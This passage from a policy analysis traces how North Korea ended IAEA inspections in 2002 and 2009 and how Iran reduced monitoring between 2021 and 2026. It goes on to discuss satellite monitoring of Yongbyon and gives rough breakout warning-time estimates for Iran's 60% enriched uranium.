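The 1993 joint statement with the United States gives this some support, because in it North Korea said that it was suspending its withdrawal, not revoking it. But if the days counted before a suspension still count nearly ten years later, any party could give notice once, suspend it on the last day and remain able to leave on one day's notice for as long as it liked. The reasons for the 1993 notice were also out of date. North Korea had cited a military exercise and a request for a special inspection, both from that year,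 while the crisis of 2002 began with uranium enrichment and fuel oil.

Kerr reports that an IAEA spokesman took the stricter view that the safeguards agreement would stay in force for three months from the January announcement, which would have bound North Korea until 10 April 2003. If the January letter was a valid notice, the two readings differ by only three months.

No competent body settled whether North Korea was still a party to the NPT. The treaty's parties issued no agreed statement on the question, and neither did the Security Council or the treaty's three depositary governments (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The IAEA, which is not a party to the treaty, said it could not determine who was. In February 2003 its Board nevertheless called North Korea's safeguards agreement binding and in force, and reported the country to the Security Council again.

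This left the agency unsure what it had to verify. If North Korea was still a party to the treaty, its safeguards agreement covered all its nuclear material, and the agency should go back to verifying the whole inventory. If it had left, an older agreement from 1977 would apply, which covered only two research facilities at Yongbyon. ElBaradei set out these alternatives in July 2003. In the IAEA's *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* in June 2008, he said he was still waiting for guidance from the treaty's parties.

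North Korea restarted the reactor without waiting for a ruling, and American officials confirmed in late February 2003 that it was running. At talks in Beijing in April, about four months after cutting the seals on the pond, North Korea told the American delegation that it had nuclear weapons and had finished reprocessing the reactor's spent fuel. By then, no inspectors were left in the country to check the claim about the fuel.

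### The inspectors return by invitation

North Korea announced its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. It had been negotiating with China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States in the six-party talks since 2003. In February 2007 the six governments agreed that North Korea would shut down and seal Yongbyon and invite IAEA staff back to monitor the shutdown. North Korea received 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil in return, according to the Arms Control Association's *NK Shuts Down Reactor; Talks Progress*.

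An agency team worked out the terms with North Korea in June, and the Board approved them on 9 July. Inspectors arrived on 14 July and three days later confirmed that the plants were shut. They installed seals, cameras and radiation monitors, and North Korea agreed to let them into any location at the three main plants for their periodic checks.

The agency called this an "ad hoc arrangement". Unlike safeguards, it did not include accounting for nuclear material or verifying it. The agency had not budgeted for the work. In his July 2007 *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, ElBaradei put the cost at €1.7 million for that year and €2.2 million for 2008, and said North Korea had requested the activities. The parties would still have to negotiate a safeguards agreement to bring the country back into the NPT, according to the text of the deal reported in The Irish Times' *N Korea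 to allow shutdown monitoring*.

The inspectors returned under narrower terms, with no mandate to find out where the plutonium was. They found that since 2002 North Korea had equipped the reprocessing plant to turn plutonium powder into metal and to melt and cast it. North Korea said that any further work on the metal had taken place elsewhere. The only nuclear material in the plant was uranium solutions and waste, according to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK)* (2007). North Korea also stated that the reactor site held no fuel beyond the rods in the core and a few damaged ones. If so, the 8,000 rods that the agency had kept under seal until December 2002 were gone.

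By June 2008 North Korea had unloaded just over a third of the fuel then in the reactor as part of disabling it, and the agency had measured every rod. The agency kept the unloaded rods and those still in the core under seals and cameras.

That September North Korea asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant and said that inspectors would have no further access there. The agency removed the equipment. The ban covered only that plant, and inspectors stayed in the country. On 13 October the IAEA announced that North Korea had again granted it access to the Yongbyon facilities.

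### April 2009

On 5 April 2009 North Korea launched a rocket that it said had put a satellite into orbit. On 13 April the Security Council condemned the launch in a statement by its president (UN News, *UN nuclear inspectors leave DPR Korea*, 2009). North Korea called the statement an infringement of its sovereignty. It declared that it would never take part in the six-party talks again or be bound by any agreement reached in them (The Washington Times, 2009).

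On 14 April 2009 North Korea told the inspectors at Yongbyon that it was ending all cooperation with the IAEA. It asked them to remove their equipment and leave as soon as possible, and said that it would reactivate all its facilities and go ahead with reprocessing spent fuel, according to the IAEA (2009). The inspectors removed their seals and switched off their cameras on 15 April, and left the next day. North Korea also ordered out four American experts who had been monitoring the plant, CBS News reported. On 25 May it announced that it had carried out a second nuclear test. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since and monitors Yongbyon largely through satellite images.

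In 2002, unlike in 2009, North Korea expelled the inspectors while it was still a party to the NPT. It ordered them out 15 days before the date on which it considered its withdrawal effective. Its withdrawal was still suspended and its safeguards agreement was in force, so it owed the inspectors access, and expelling them was a breach however the withdrawal was later judged. Other governments learned of the exit from the cut seals, because the withdrawal letter came 19 days after North Korea disabled the cameras at the pond.

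The inspectors in North Korea in 2009 were there at its invitation. By its own account, North Korea had left the NPT six years earlier, and the 2007 arrangement had not brought it back in. It had admitted them in return for fuel oil and a place in a negotiation, and it withdrew permission when the negotiation broke down. In 2002 the agency had protested for over two weeks that North Korea had no right to touch the equipment, but in 2009 its inspectors packed up within two days.

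When North Korea ended the monitoring in April 2009, it breached a binding Security Council resolution that it had never accepted. The Council had passed the resolution after the 2006 test. It demanded that North Korea return to the NPT, which suggests that North Korea had left. But it also required North Korea to observe the duties of the treaty's parties and the terms of its safeguards agreement, and to give the IAEA more access than these required. These obligations applied whether or not North Korea was still a party to the treaty.

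## Iran, 2021 to 2026

Iran has cut back monitoring of its nuclear program in steps over more than five years, whereas North Korea ended monitoring at Yongbyon in less than three weeks in 2002. Iran has never given notice that it is leaving the NPT. The legal argument about each step depends on which of Iran's three commitments covered the monitoring that stopped: its safeguards agreement, in force since 1974; the Additional Protocol, which it signed in 2003 but never ratified; or the 2015 nuclear deal.

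### February 2021: Iran keeps the recordings

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 deal. USIP describes this as retaliation for the killing of a leading nuclear scientist in November 2020, reportedly by Israel. The United States had already left the deal, and Iran called the monitoring measures voluntary. Much of this monitoring covered things outside ordinary safeguards, such as workshops that make centrifuge parts and contain no uranium. Ending it affected Iran's commitments under the deal but not its safeguards agreement.

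Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol on the same day. It had applied the protocol provisionally from December 2003 to February 2006, and again from January 2016, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Inspectors could no longer visit places Iran had not declared at short notice, and Iran stopped updating its declarations. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), a report to the Board dated 27 February, Grossi wrote only that this went against resolutions of the Security Council and the Board. The agency does not call it a breach of the safeguards agreement. The Council had "called upon" Iran to follow the protocol, which is weaker than ordering it to.

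Grossi does allege that Iran breached its safeguards agreement through a less conspicuous change that day, when it stopped following a reporting rule called modified Code 3.1. The rule requires a state to send the agency design information for a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. Under the older version, the information is due only 180 days before the first nuclear material arrives, so Iran could build most of a plant before having to tell the agency. Iran accepted the modified rule in 2003, and its safeguards agreement allows changes to such arrangements only if the agency agrees.

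The cameras kept running after 23 February. Iran's atomic energy organisation and the IAEA had agreed a temporary arrangement under which inspectors could service the equipment every three months, while the recordings stayed in Iran under seal. Iran used the recordings as a bargaining chip, offering to hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions as part of a return to the deal. The agency could not view the footage in the meantime, but it hoped to recover the whole record later.

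The arrangement depended on recordings that existed only in Iran. In June 2021 an incident at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj damaged some of the agency's equipment and destroyed data. Iran did not let inspectors install replacement cameras there until December, and the agency could not be sure that the workshop had been idle until then. The IAEA's *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022) concluded that the agency could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge about centrifuge rotor tubes (the cylinders that spin) and bellows (flexible joints in the rotor). The agency could still check whether Iran's eventual declarations fitted the remaining recordings.

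### June 2022: three to four weeks

On 8 June 2022 the Board censured Iran, by 30 votes to 2 with 3 abstentions, for failing to explain traces of uranium at three undeclared sites. In a letter dated the same day, Iran told the agency that it would remove the equipment "utilized beyond Iran's CSA commitments", meaning beyond what its safeguards agreement required. This equipment included the 27 cameras, a device at Natanz that continuously measured enrichment levels, and a flow meter at a plant that makes heavy water, which some reactors need. *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal* (Gambrell, 2022) lists the cameras' locations as sites in Tehran, Isfahan and Natanz and the Arak reactor.

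Inspectors began taking the cameras down on 9 June and stored them on site with their recordings, under agency seals. Iran was careful to leave in place the roughly 40 cameras covered by its safeguards agreement, so the step again affected only the 2015 deal. But it ended the filming of centrifuge production, and Grossi warned that Iran could now make centrifuges and move them to unknown places.

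Grossi estimated that the agency had three to four weeks before it lost continuity of knowledge. He told reporters that he based the estimate on what his experts knew about Iran's workshops and how much they could produce. If the workshops could make at most 10 rotor tubes a week, to use an invented figure, the cameras would have recorded up to 670 tubes in the 67 weeks from February 2021 to June 2022. A four-week gap would add up to 40 unfilmed tubes, a small uncertainty beside the recorded total. After a year without cameras, the uncertainty would be up to 520 tubes, and Iran's own declaration would be almost the only evidence of the true number.

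The estimate was therefore a judgement about how much guesswork the agency could tolerate. It also assumed that the sealed recordings would survive and that Iran would let the equipment back in. When asked what would happen to the recordings, Grossi said this was "not clear". Because of the losses at Karaj, the agency could now hope for a consistency check at most.

Grossi called a longer gap a "fatal blow" to reviving the deal, because the agency could not tell the parties what Iran possessed at the start. He accepted that inspectors could still compare Iran's declarations with other evidence later, but said this would not give the parties the accuracy they needed. The deal was not revived. Despite sixteen months of sealed recordings, the IAEA could provide no information in February 2026 on Iran's stock of centrifuges. It attributed this to its lack of access to the workshops since February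 2021.

### September 2023: the experienced inspectors

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. Grossi said they made up about a third of the core group assigned to Iran. He condemned the decision but conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

This step, unlike those of 2021 and 2022, used a right within the safeguards agreement. Other inspectors kept visiting Iran's enrichment plants, which made it hard to prove that the refusals obstructed inspections and so broke the agreement. But the agency lost expertise that it cannot replace by sending equally qualified people. An inspector who has walked through an enrichment hall for years may notice a change in the piping that a newcomer would miss.

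### June 2025: the strikes and the suspension law

On 12 June 2025, the day the Board found Iran in non-compliance, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency asked to see it immediately and Iran agreed. Israel began its attacks on Iran the next day, and the agency cancelled the visit. The United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and Israel's attacks continued until 24 June.

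In June 2025, the war stopped inspections before Iran did. The agency halted them when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, a newsletter article, states that Iran asked them to leave, but the IAEA's reports describe the withdrawal as the agency's own decision.

As the strikes began, Iran told the agency that it had "already adopted special measures to protect its nuclear equipment and materials" and would explain them in due time, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. Iran has since given the agency no account of what happened to its highly enriched uranium. Safeguards start from the state's own accounts, so inspectors now have neither an account of this uranium nor a chance to check one.

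Iran's parliament had meanwhile passed a law requiring the government to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. Of the 223 members present, 221 voted for it, according to Mehr News Agency's *الانسحاب من معاهدة حظر الانتشار النووي*. The suspension lasts until conditions are met, including respect for Iran's sovereignty and territorial integrity, security for its nuclear facilities and scientists, and acceptance of its right to enrich uranium at home. The president signed the law into force on 2 July.

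This was the first of Iran's steps to affect the core of the safeguards agreement, which is accounting for nuclear material and giving inspectors access to it. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend the agreement "under any circumstances". He asked for a special report on the enriched uranium and updated design information on the bombed plants. At the end of July the agency reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, so a check of the stock was already overdue.

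### The limited return

Despite the law, Iran allowed some inspections. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant at the end of August 2025. On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Grossi told the Board that the agency was keeping the text confidential because it dealt with the practical conduct of safeguards (IAEA, 2025).

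Grossi said the Cairo agreement covered all facilities in Iran, including the bombed ones. But Iran said the agreement itself "does not create access" and that inspections would need separate negotiations, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. By mid-November Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. On 20 November the Board adopted another resolution asking for information about the uranium, and Iran declared the agreement terminated the same day.

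Inspectors nevertheless continued to visit undamaged facilities. Of the 22 nuclear facilities Iran had declared, the agency counted 13 that the June 2025 strikes had not affected. By 27 February 2026 inspectors had visited 12 of these at least once since the strikes. The thirteenth was a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. They had not inspected the bombed sites, and Iran had not sent the reports that its safeguards agreement requires.

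Iran's suspension of cooperation had become, in the terms of the earlier table, a refusal of access to particular places. The agency could confirm that two facilities in Tehran were not separating plutonium in late December, but it could confirm nothing about the enrichment plants. In early February it asked to inspect the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, because satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance. Iran answered that normal safeguards were "untenable" in the circumstances.

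### The war of 2026 and the position in late November

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA again stopped its work there. Iran reported several attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April, and satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors returned to Bushehr from 1 to 3 June but had no access to any other facility during that reporting period, including the undamaged ones.

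A wider return seemed possible later that month. The two sides signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead, with the details under discussion, as Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported on 24 June. According to Iran, the United States broke the memorandum after three weeks and resumed its attacks. Inspectors visited Bushehr again in September.

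In November Grossi asked Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would allow inspectors back, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The table shows the situation at the end of that month. "Undamaged" means not damaged in the strikes of June 2025.

| Facilities | Number | Last visit by inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Bushehr nuclear power plant | 3 | September 2026 |
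| Other undamaged facilities with nuclear material or reactors | 9 | Between October 2025 and February 2026 |
| Karun power plant, under construction | 1 | None since the strikes; it held no nuclear material in February 2026 |
| Bombed facilities at Natanz, Fordow, Isfahan and Khondab | 8 | Before 13 June 2025 |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | 1 | Never |

The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from Iran's information and past operating records. No inspector has since checked how much of the uranium survives or where it is.

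The agency knows even less about the new plant at Isfahan. It does not know the plant's exact location, whether it holds nuclear material or whether it works. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* places it inside the tunnel complex there, but this is the institute's own assessment. In February 2026 Iran said that the plant had been attacked. The agency offered to examine the design information in Tehran rather than at the site, but by September Iran had still not supplied it. Modified Code 3.1 would have required Iran to give the agency design information as soon as it decided to build the plant.

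### Danger, impossibility and the duty to report

Iran's practical objection is that demands for access during the war are an attempt to gather intelligence for further attacks. It also accuses Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel. Savage Minds reports this accusation but gives no evidence for it. Iran has stronger grounds for fearing new attacks. The war of 2026 began two days after a round of American-Iranian talks that Grossi had attended to advise on verification, and the United States, which took part in the bombing, is one of the governments now demanding access.

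Whether Iran's fear of leaks justifies secrecy depends on the site. The attackers already know where Natanz and Fordow are and can photograph them from above, though an inspector could still learn what survived underground. Natanz was attacked again in March 2026 even though Iran was keeping inspectors out. The objection is most convincing for the enriched uranium and the new plant at Isfahan, because a leak could reveal their locations to an attacker, but these are also what the agency most needs to find.

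Iran also complains that safeguards did nothing to protect the plants they covered. On 29 November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of its atomic energy organisation, said the agency could not demand inspections of threatened sites while refusing to condemn the strikes on them (Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). On the first day of the attacks in 2025, Grossi had told the Board that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. He also recalled resolutions by the agency's members that called such attacks violations of the UN Charter, but this fell short of the condemnation Iran wanted.

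Iran's complaint has little legal force, because a safeguards agreement provides for inspections but not for protection. It has more political force, because a state accepts inspectors partly so that other states will believe its programme is peaceful and leave it alone. Iran's critics can reply that the Board had found it in non-compliance a day before the strikes, so the inspections had not produced that confidence. But a government deciding whether to admit inspectors will notice that Israel and the United States bombed plants the agency was still visiting.

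*Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026) sets out Iran's legal case most fully. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, told the Board on 9 September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", for the same reason that had led the agency to withdraw its inspectors. He relied on Article 61 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers events that make performance impossible, and Article 62, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances. He also insisted that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended its safeguards obligations".

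These claims are hard to reconcile. Articles 61 and 62 are grounds for ending or suspending a treaty, but Najafi said Iran had done neither, although its parliament had ordered a suspension of cooperation. Article 61 also requires that something indispensable to the treaty has disappeared or been destroyed. That might excuse Iran from showing inspectors a hall that no longer exists, but not uranium that it has since moved or can still reach. On Article 62, Iran has a better case than Russia had over New START, because foreign attacks on its nuclear plants are directly connected to inspections there. But Iran still has to show that the change radically transformed its obligations, and its duties to report and to admit inspectors are much the same as before.

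Force majeure fits more closely. This rule in the law of state responsibility excuses a state while an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes performance materially impossible. It would leave the safeguards agreement in force, as Najafi says it is, but would excuse Iran only from what it cannot do. Some underground sites may qualify for a time, because Iranian officials say the bombing has blocked every route to them, according to Mohammed (2026), in *Grossi*. Force majeure is less likely to excuse Iran for refusing access that is possible but dangerous.

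The IAEA and the Western powers respond that the duty still applies. In February Grossi told Iran that it could not make cooperation depend on the removal of "perceived threats", but said the agency was ready to discuss how inspectors would reach the bombed sites. In a joint statement, published by the UK government as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States argue that "no current technical or nuclear safety reason" prevents access. They repeated the point on 19 November and accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (2026). Najafi replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

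Iran fears being bombed, not radiation or blocked tunnels, so the absence of a technical obstacle does not answer its fear. Two other facts count more heavily against Iran. It admitted inspectors to Bushehr five weeks after the last attack it had reported there, so hostilities do not make every inspection impossible. It has also withheld reports that its officials could write in an office in Tehran. Iran can argue that revealing where the uranium is would be dangerous, but it would then be defending secrecy and conceding that it could send the report.

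Inspections stopped in June 2025 because the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. Iran then refused to let them resume at the bombed sites before the next war, although inspectors were working elsewhere in the country and asking for access. Since February 2026 the two causes have been harder to separate. Eslami says Iran has no problem with readmitting inspectors to all its facilities, as before the war, but the IAEA cannot meet most of Iran's conditions, such as an end to threats.

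### Bills to leave the treaty

Formal withdrawal from the NPT is the one step Iran has not taken. Members of parliament have registered at least ten withdrawal bills, and one member said he and his colleagues had prepared theirs more than a year earlier, according to Mehr News Agency. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported that lawmakers submitted a bill to the board in September 2026. In November a senior member, quoted in Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), questioned the treaty's relevance after the attacks.

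Parliament had not adopted any of these bills by 23 November 2026. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs its national security commission, said it would pass one under urgent procedures as soon as the state's leaders decided to leave the NPT, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. The foreign ministry's spokesman said there was no such decision and that Iran kept to its obligations while it remained a party, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте*. The bills therefore work as a threat that the government can carry out quickly.

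Even if a withdrawal bill passed, the government would still have to give notice under Article X and state its reasons before Iran could leave the treaty. Attacks on its nuclear plants would be easier to defend as a reason than the military exercise North Korea cited in 1993. Until the notice period ended, the agency would keep its right to visit the bombed plants at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran has not admitted an inspector to these plants since the attacks of June 2025.

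## What outsiders can still know, and how much warning they get

When a state ends monitoring, some of what other governments know about its programme goes out of date faster than the rest. They still know where its reactors are, but their count of its centrifuges becomes less accurate with every machine the state builds. Whether inspectors can complete the record later depends on whether the unrecorded items still exist and can be measured, and on whether anyone has an independent figure for how many there should be.

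### What inspectors can rebuild

The sealed store described earlier is the easy case, because inspectors can measure the cans again. Plutonium and the waste from making it also keep traces of their history, which is how inspectors found the mismatch in North Korea's account in 1992.

Iran's enriched uranium is harder to account for because some of it may lie under rubble. If Iran readmitted inspectors and they found 400 kg of the 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, the missing 40.9 kg would contain about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost one significant quantity. It might be buried in a collapsed hall or hidden in another tunnel, and measuring the 400 kg would not show which. The same problem applies to another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, whose whereabouts are also unknown, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

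Centrifuge parts are the hardest case. In June 2022 the IAEA still hoped to check Iran's declarations if its cameras came back within three to four weeks. It warned that a longer gap would require "significantly more stringent safeguards measures". By September 2025 it had concluded that continuity of knowledge about the production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate "will not be possible to restore" (IAEA 2025).

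Inspectors who returned to a rotor workshop could establish a minimum for the number of rotors made by counting the tubes on the shelves and the machines in the enrichment halls. The speed of the equipment would give them a loose maximum for that workshop. Production logs and purchase records would narrow the range only if they were honest, and a state that had hidden machines would adjust its logs to match. New tubes have never touched uranium, so they carry no radioactive trace. If there was a second, undeclared workshop, there would be no maximum for the total. So inspectors could not confirm that the state's declaration was complete, though they could disprove it by finding a machine it omitted.

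### Watching Yongbyon from outside

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since April 2009, so Yongbyon is a long test of monitoring without the host state's consent. The agency relies on satellite images and published material, including North Korean state media. It looks mainly for steam, cooling water and construction.

Steam at Yongbyon is a sign of reprocessing. It strips out volatile waste products early in a campaign and later supplies heat to shrink and solidify the waste, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025). Steam alone does not show that plutonium is being separated at the time, but its duration is informative. SpaceWar reported that the steam plant ran from late April to early May in 2018, which the IAEA judged too short to reprocess a complete reactor core. The institute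 estimated that the 2025 campaign yielded four to six kilograms of plutonium, but called the amount uncertain.

Reactors must release heat, so they are hard to run unnoticed. The IAEA saw no sign that the 5-megawatt reactor was operating from early December 2018 until July 2021, when it began discharging cooling water again, according to Janes' *North Korea appears to have restarted nuclear reactor at Yongbyon, says IAEA*. In October 2023 a strong outflow of water appeared at a newer light water reactor nearby. The agency later found that the water was warm, which it took as a sign that the reactor had started a self-sustaining chain reaction (IAEA, 2023).

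Outsiders can learn less about a centrifuge plant. North Korea began constructing a building at Yongbyon in mid-December 2024, and CSIS (2026), an American think tank, followed the work in satellite images. In June 2025 Grossi said publicly that the building resembled the enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. Workers then connected it to the power supply and added backup generators and six cooling units, according to Benin Web TV's *Corée du Nord* (2026), which summarises the IAEA's latest annual report, dated 28 August 2026.

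That report identifies the building as the second enrichment plant at Yongbyon. According to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*, the agency identified it by comparing the satellite images with photographs that state media published after Kim Jong Un visited in June 2026. The photographs show cascades (groups of linked centrifuges) on both floors, and the agency thinks the building could hold up to 28. It also found signs that an annex at Kangson had been operating since January. EU (2026), a statement to the IAEA's Board that draws on the report, says both reactors, the reprocessing plant and the older enrichment plant at Yongbyon are still running.

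Benin Web TV reports that the IAEA cannot confirm how many of the 28 cascades are complete or how much they are used. Grossi said in April that production increases were "not easy to calculate" without a visit, according to Euronews (2026). The agency also lacks the information to assess whether the light water reactor is safe.

Outside estimates of output and weapons show how much this leaves open:

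- The James Martin Center calculated in 2025 that 28 cascades, with 4,592 centrifuges, could produce about 85 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, according to Infobae's *Corea del Norte construyó una nueva planta de enriquecimiento de uranio* (2026).
- VERTIC, a British research group on treaty verification, puts the capacity of all the known plants together at about 375 kg a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026).
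- For finished warheads, President Trump gave a figure of 57 in August 2026. South Korea's defence minister said 80 to 120 a day later.
- The Federation of American Scientists had estimated about 60 in March, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (2026).

Remote monitoring at Yongbyon has thus been good at showing where facilities are and whether they are running, but not how much they produce. It still took about 18 months from groundbreaking to identify the new building firmly, even though Yongbyon is a known site that analysts photograph constantly, and the decisive photographs came from the North Korean government, which wanted people to see them. On 18 November 2026 Grossi told the Board that North Korea had expanded the older enrichment plant too, which analysts at NK Pro had already reported in September (Zwirko, 2026, *UN watchdog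 voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*).

Iran is a less favourable case for monitoring from outside. In March 2026 satellite images let the IAEA confirm severe damage to the heavy water plant at Khondab two days after Iran reported an attack there. But such images can't show what is inside a truck. When they showed regular activity at bombed enrichment sites the month before, inspectors did not know what the work was, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026).

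Seismic stations abroad need no consent either, and they can register an underground nuclear test within minutes. But detecting a test is too late to warn of a first bomb, because the state has already built it. North Korea last tested in 2017, so its nuclear expansion since then has produced no seismic signal of this kind. Air samplers downwind can pick up krypton-85, a radioactive gas that reprocessing releases, though the wind dilutes it and other countries' plants release it too. Air sampling is less useful for detecting enrichment, which releases very little material.

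The remaining source is intelligence from spies, intercepted messages and defectors, which can reveal what happens inside buildings. Outsiders can't easily judge this intelligence because governments rarely publish their evidence. The Business Times reports that the United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests that it doesn't know everything it wants to. Iran called the reward "appalling" and said it could push inspectors into gathering intelligence for Washington. Offering the reward to make up for lost inspections may therefore have made it harder to restore them.

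The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of the 60% uranium remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In June, Grossi called it a "widespread impression" that the stock was still where it had been before the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Nobody has measured the material to confirm whether that impression is right.

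### Warning time and the 60% stock

Warning time is the time between the first sign of an exit and the point at which the state has what the treaty was meant to deny it. Counting from the day the state starts, a warning is useful only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time the state needs

Iran's stock shows how short the warning can be. Its 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or roughly ten significant quantities. Grossi has said the stock could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs, but that this does not mean Iran has one, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

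The time needed to raise it to 90%, the usual level for weapons, depends on the separative work, a measure of the effort of sorting uranium-235 from the rest:

work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms, and p, w and f are their shares of uranium-235. Making 1 kg of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units of work with waste at 0.3% uranium-235. Starting from 60% enriched uranium, with waste at 20%, takes about 2.2 units, so the great majority of the work is already done at 60%.

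The James Martin Center's 2025 estimate for North Korea, 85 kg a year, can be used to gauge the machines' capacity. If that figure means 90% material made from natural uranium on those terms, each cascade of 164 centrifuges does about 586 units of work a year. One significant quantity, 27.8 kg at 90%, would need about 62 units, which a single cascade could do in 39 days. The cascade would need nearly a year to process the whole stock, which would yield about nine significant quantities because some uranium-235 stays in the waste.

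The calculation assumes that the uranium survived as usable uranium hexafluoride, the form fed into centrifuges, that Iran can reach it, and that Iran's machines perform like the North Korean ones. It also leaves out the time to build and fill the cascade and any losses in running it. Iran might therefore need longer, although its better machines could be faster. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran had installed about 22,000 centrifuges, including about 14,700 advanced ones, according to Iran International. The Arms Control Association reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants and that Iranian officials say enrichment has stopped. But Iran would not need many machines; 164 is under 1% of the installed total, and that many could go missing unnoticed during a gap in the filming of workshops.

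For the last stage, the table adds a rough figure of one to three weeks, which is the time the IAEA allows for turning highly enriched oxide into bomb parts. Detection within two days roughly matches the near-daily inspections Iran received before June 2025, and 30 days is the agency's target for detecting the diversion of one significant quantity.

| Machines | Time to enrich one significant quantity | Total, with bomb parts | Left to decide and act if detection takes 2 days | Left if detection takes 30 days |
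|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cascade | 39 days | 46 to 60 days | 44 to 58 days | 16 to 30 days |
| 28 cascades | 1 to 2 days | 8 to 22 days | 6 to 20 days | None |

With daily inspections and a small plant, governments would have about six to eight weeks to respond. That is enough time for an emergency session of the Security Council or a military strike, but much less than the nearly 15 months the Board took to refer Iran. With a large plant, they would have three weeks at most, even with daily inspections. Without inspections, nobody can say how long detection would take. At Yongbyon, about six months passed before Grossi publicly compared the new building to an enrichment plant, and a cascade in an existing tunnel might never appear in an image.

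By the end of November 2026, inspectors had been away from Iran's enrichment plants for more than 17 months, far longer than any total in the table. Outsiders therefore cannot treat the work Iran still has to do as a safety margin. They have to guess whether Iran has a working cascade and whether its leaders have decided to use one.

### Is an expulsion itself an alarm?

Expelling inspectors alerts other governments that something is wrong, so they can start to respond that day, but it doesn't reveal the state's motive. The state may want a concession, fear an attack or have decided to build a bomb, and on the day of the expulsion these all look much the same.

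In an invented example, 100 states are under inspection, of which 85 are content with the treaty, 5 want a concession, 5 fear an attack and 5 have decided to build a bomb. If four states in each group of five expel their inspectors, and no contented state does, there are 12 expulsions, four of them by states building a bomb. Learning of an expulsion should therefore raise the estimated probability of a bomb programme from 5% to 33%. That is plenty of reason to investigate but a weak basis for going to war, because two in three expulsions have another cause. The fifth state building a bomb gives no such warning, because it keeps its inspectors and works somewhere they do not visit, as Iraq did before 1991.

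North Korea's record shows how hard it is to infer a state's intent from its treatment of inspectors. In September 2008 it barred them from its reprocessing plant and let them back within weeks. In April 2009 it expelled them and announced a nuclear test less than six weeks later. A state's handling of its nuclear material is a better guide. In December 2002 North Korea cut the seals on its spent fuel and said it would restart the reactor, whereas Iran in 2021 left the cameras running and kept the recordings to use in negotiations. This guide is also imperfect, since a state seeking larger concessions may begin with threats involving its most dangerous material.

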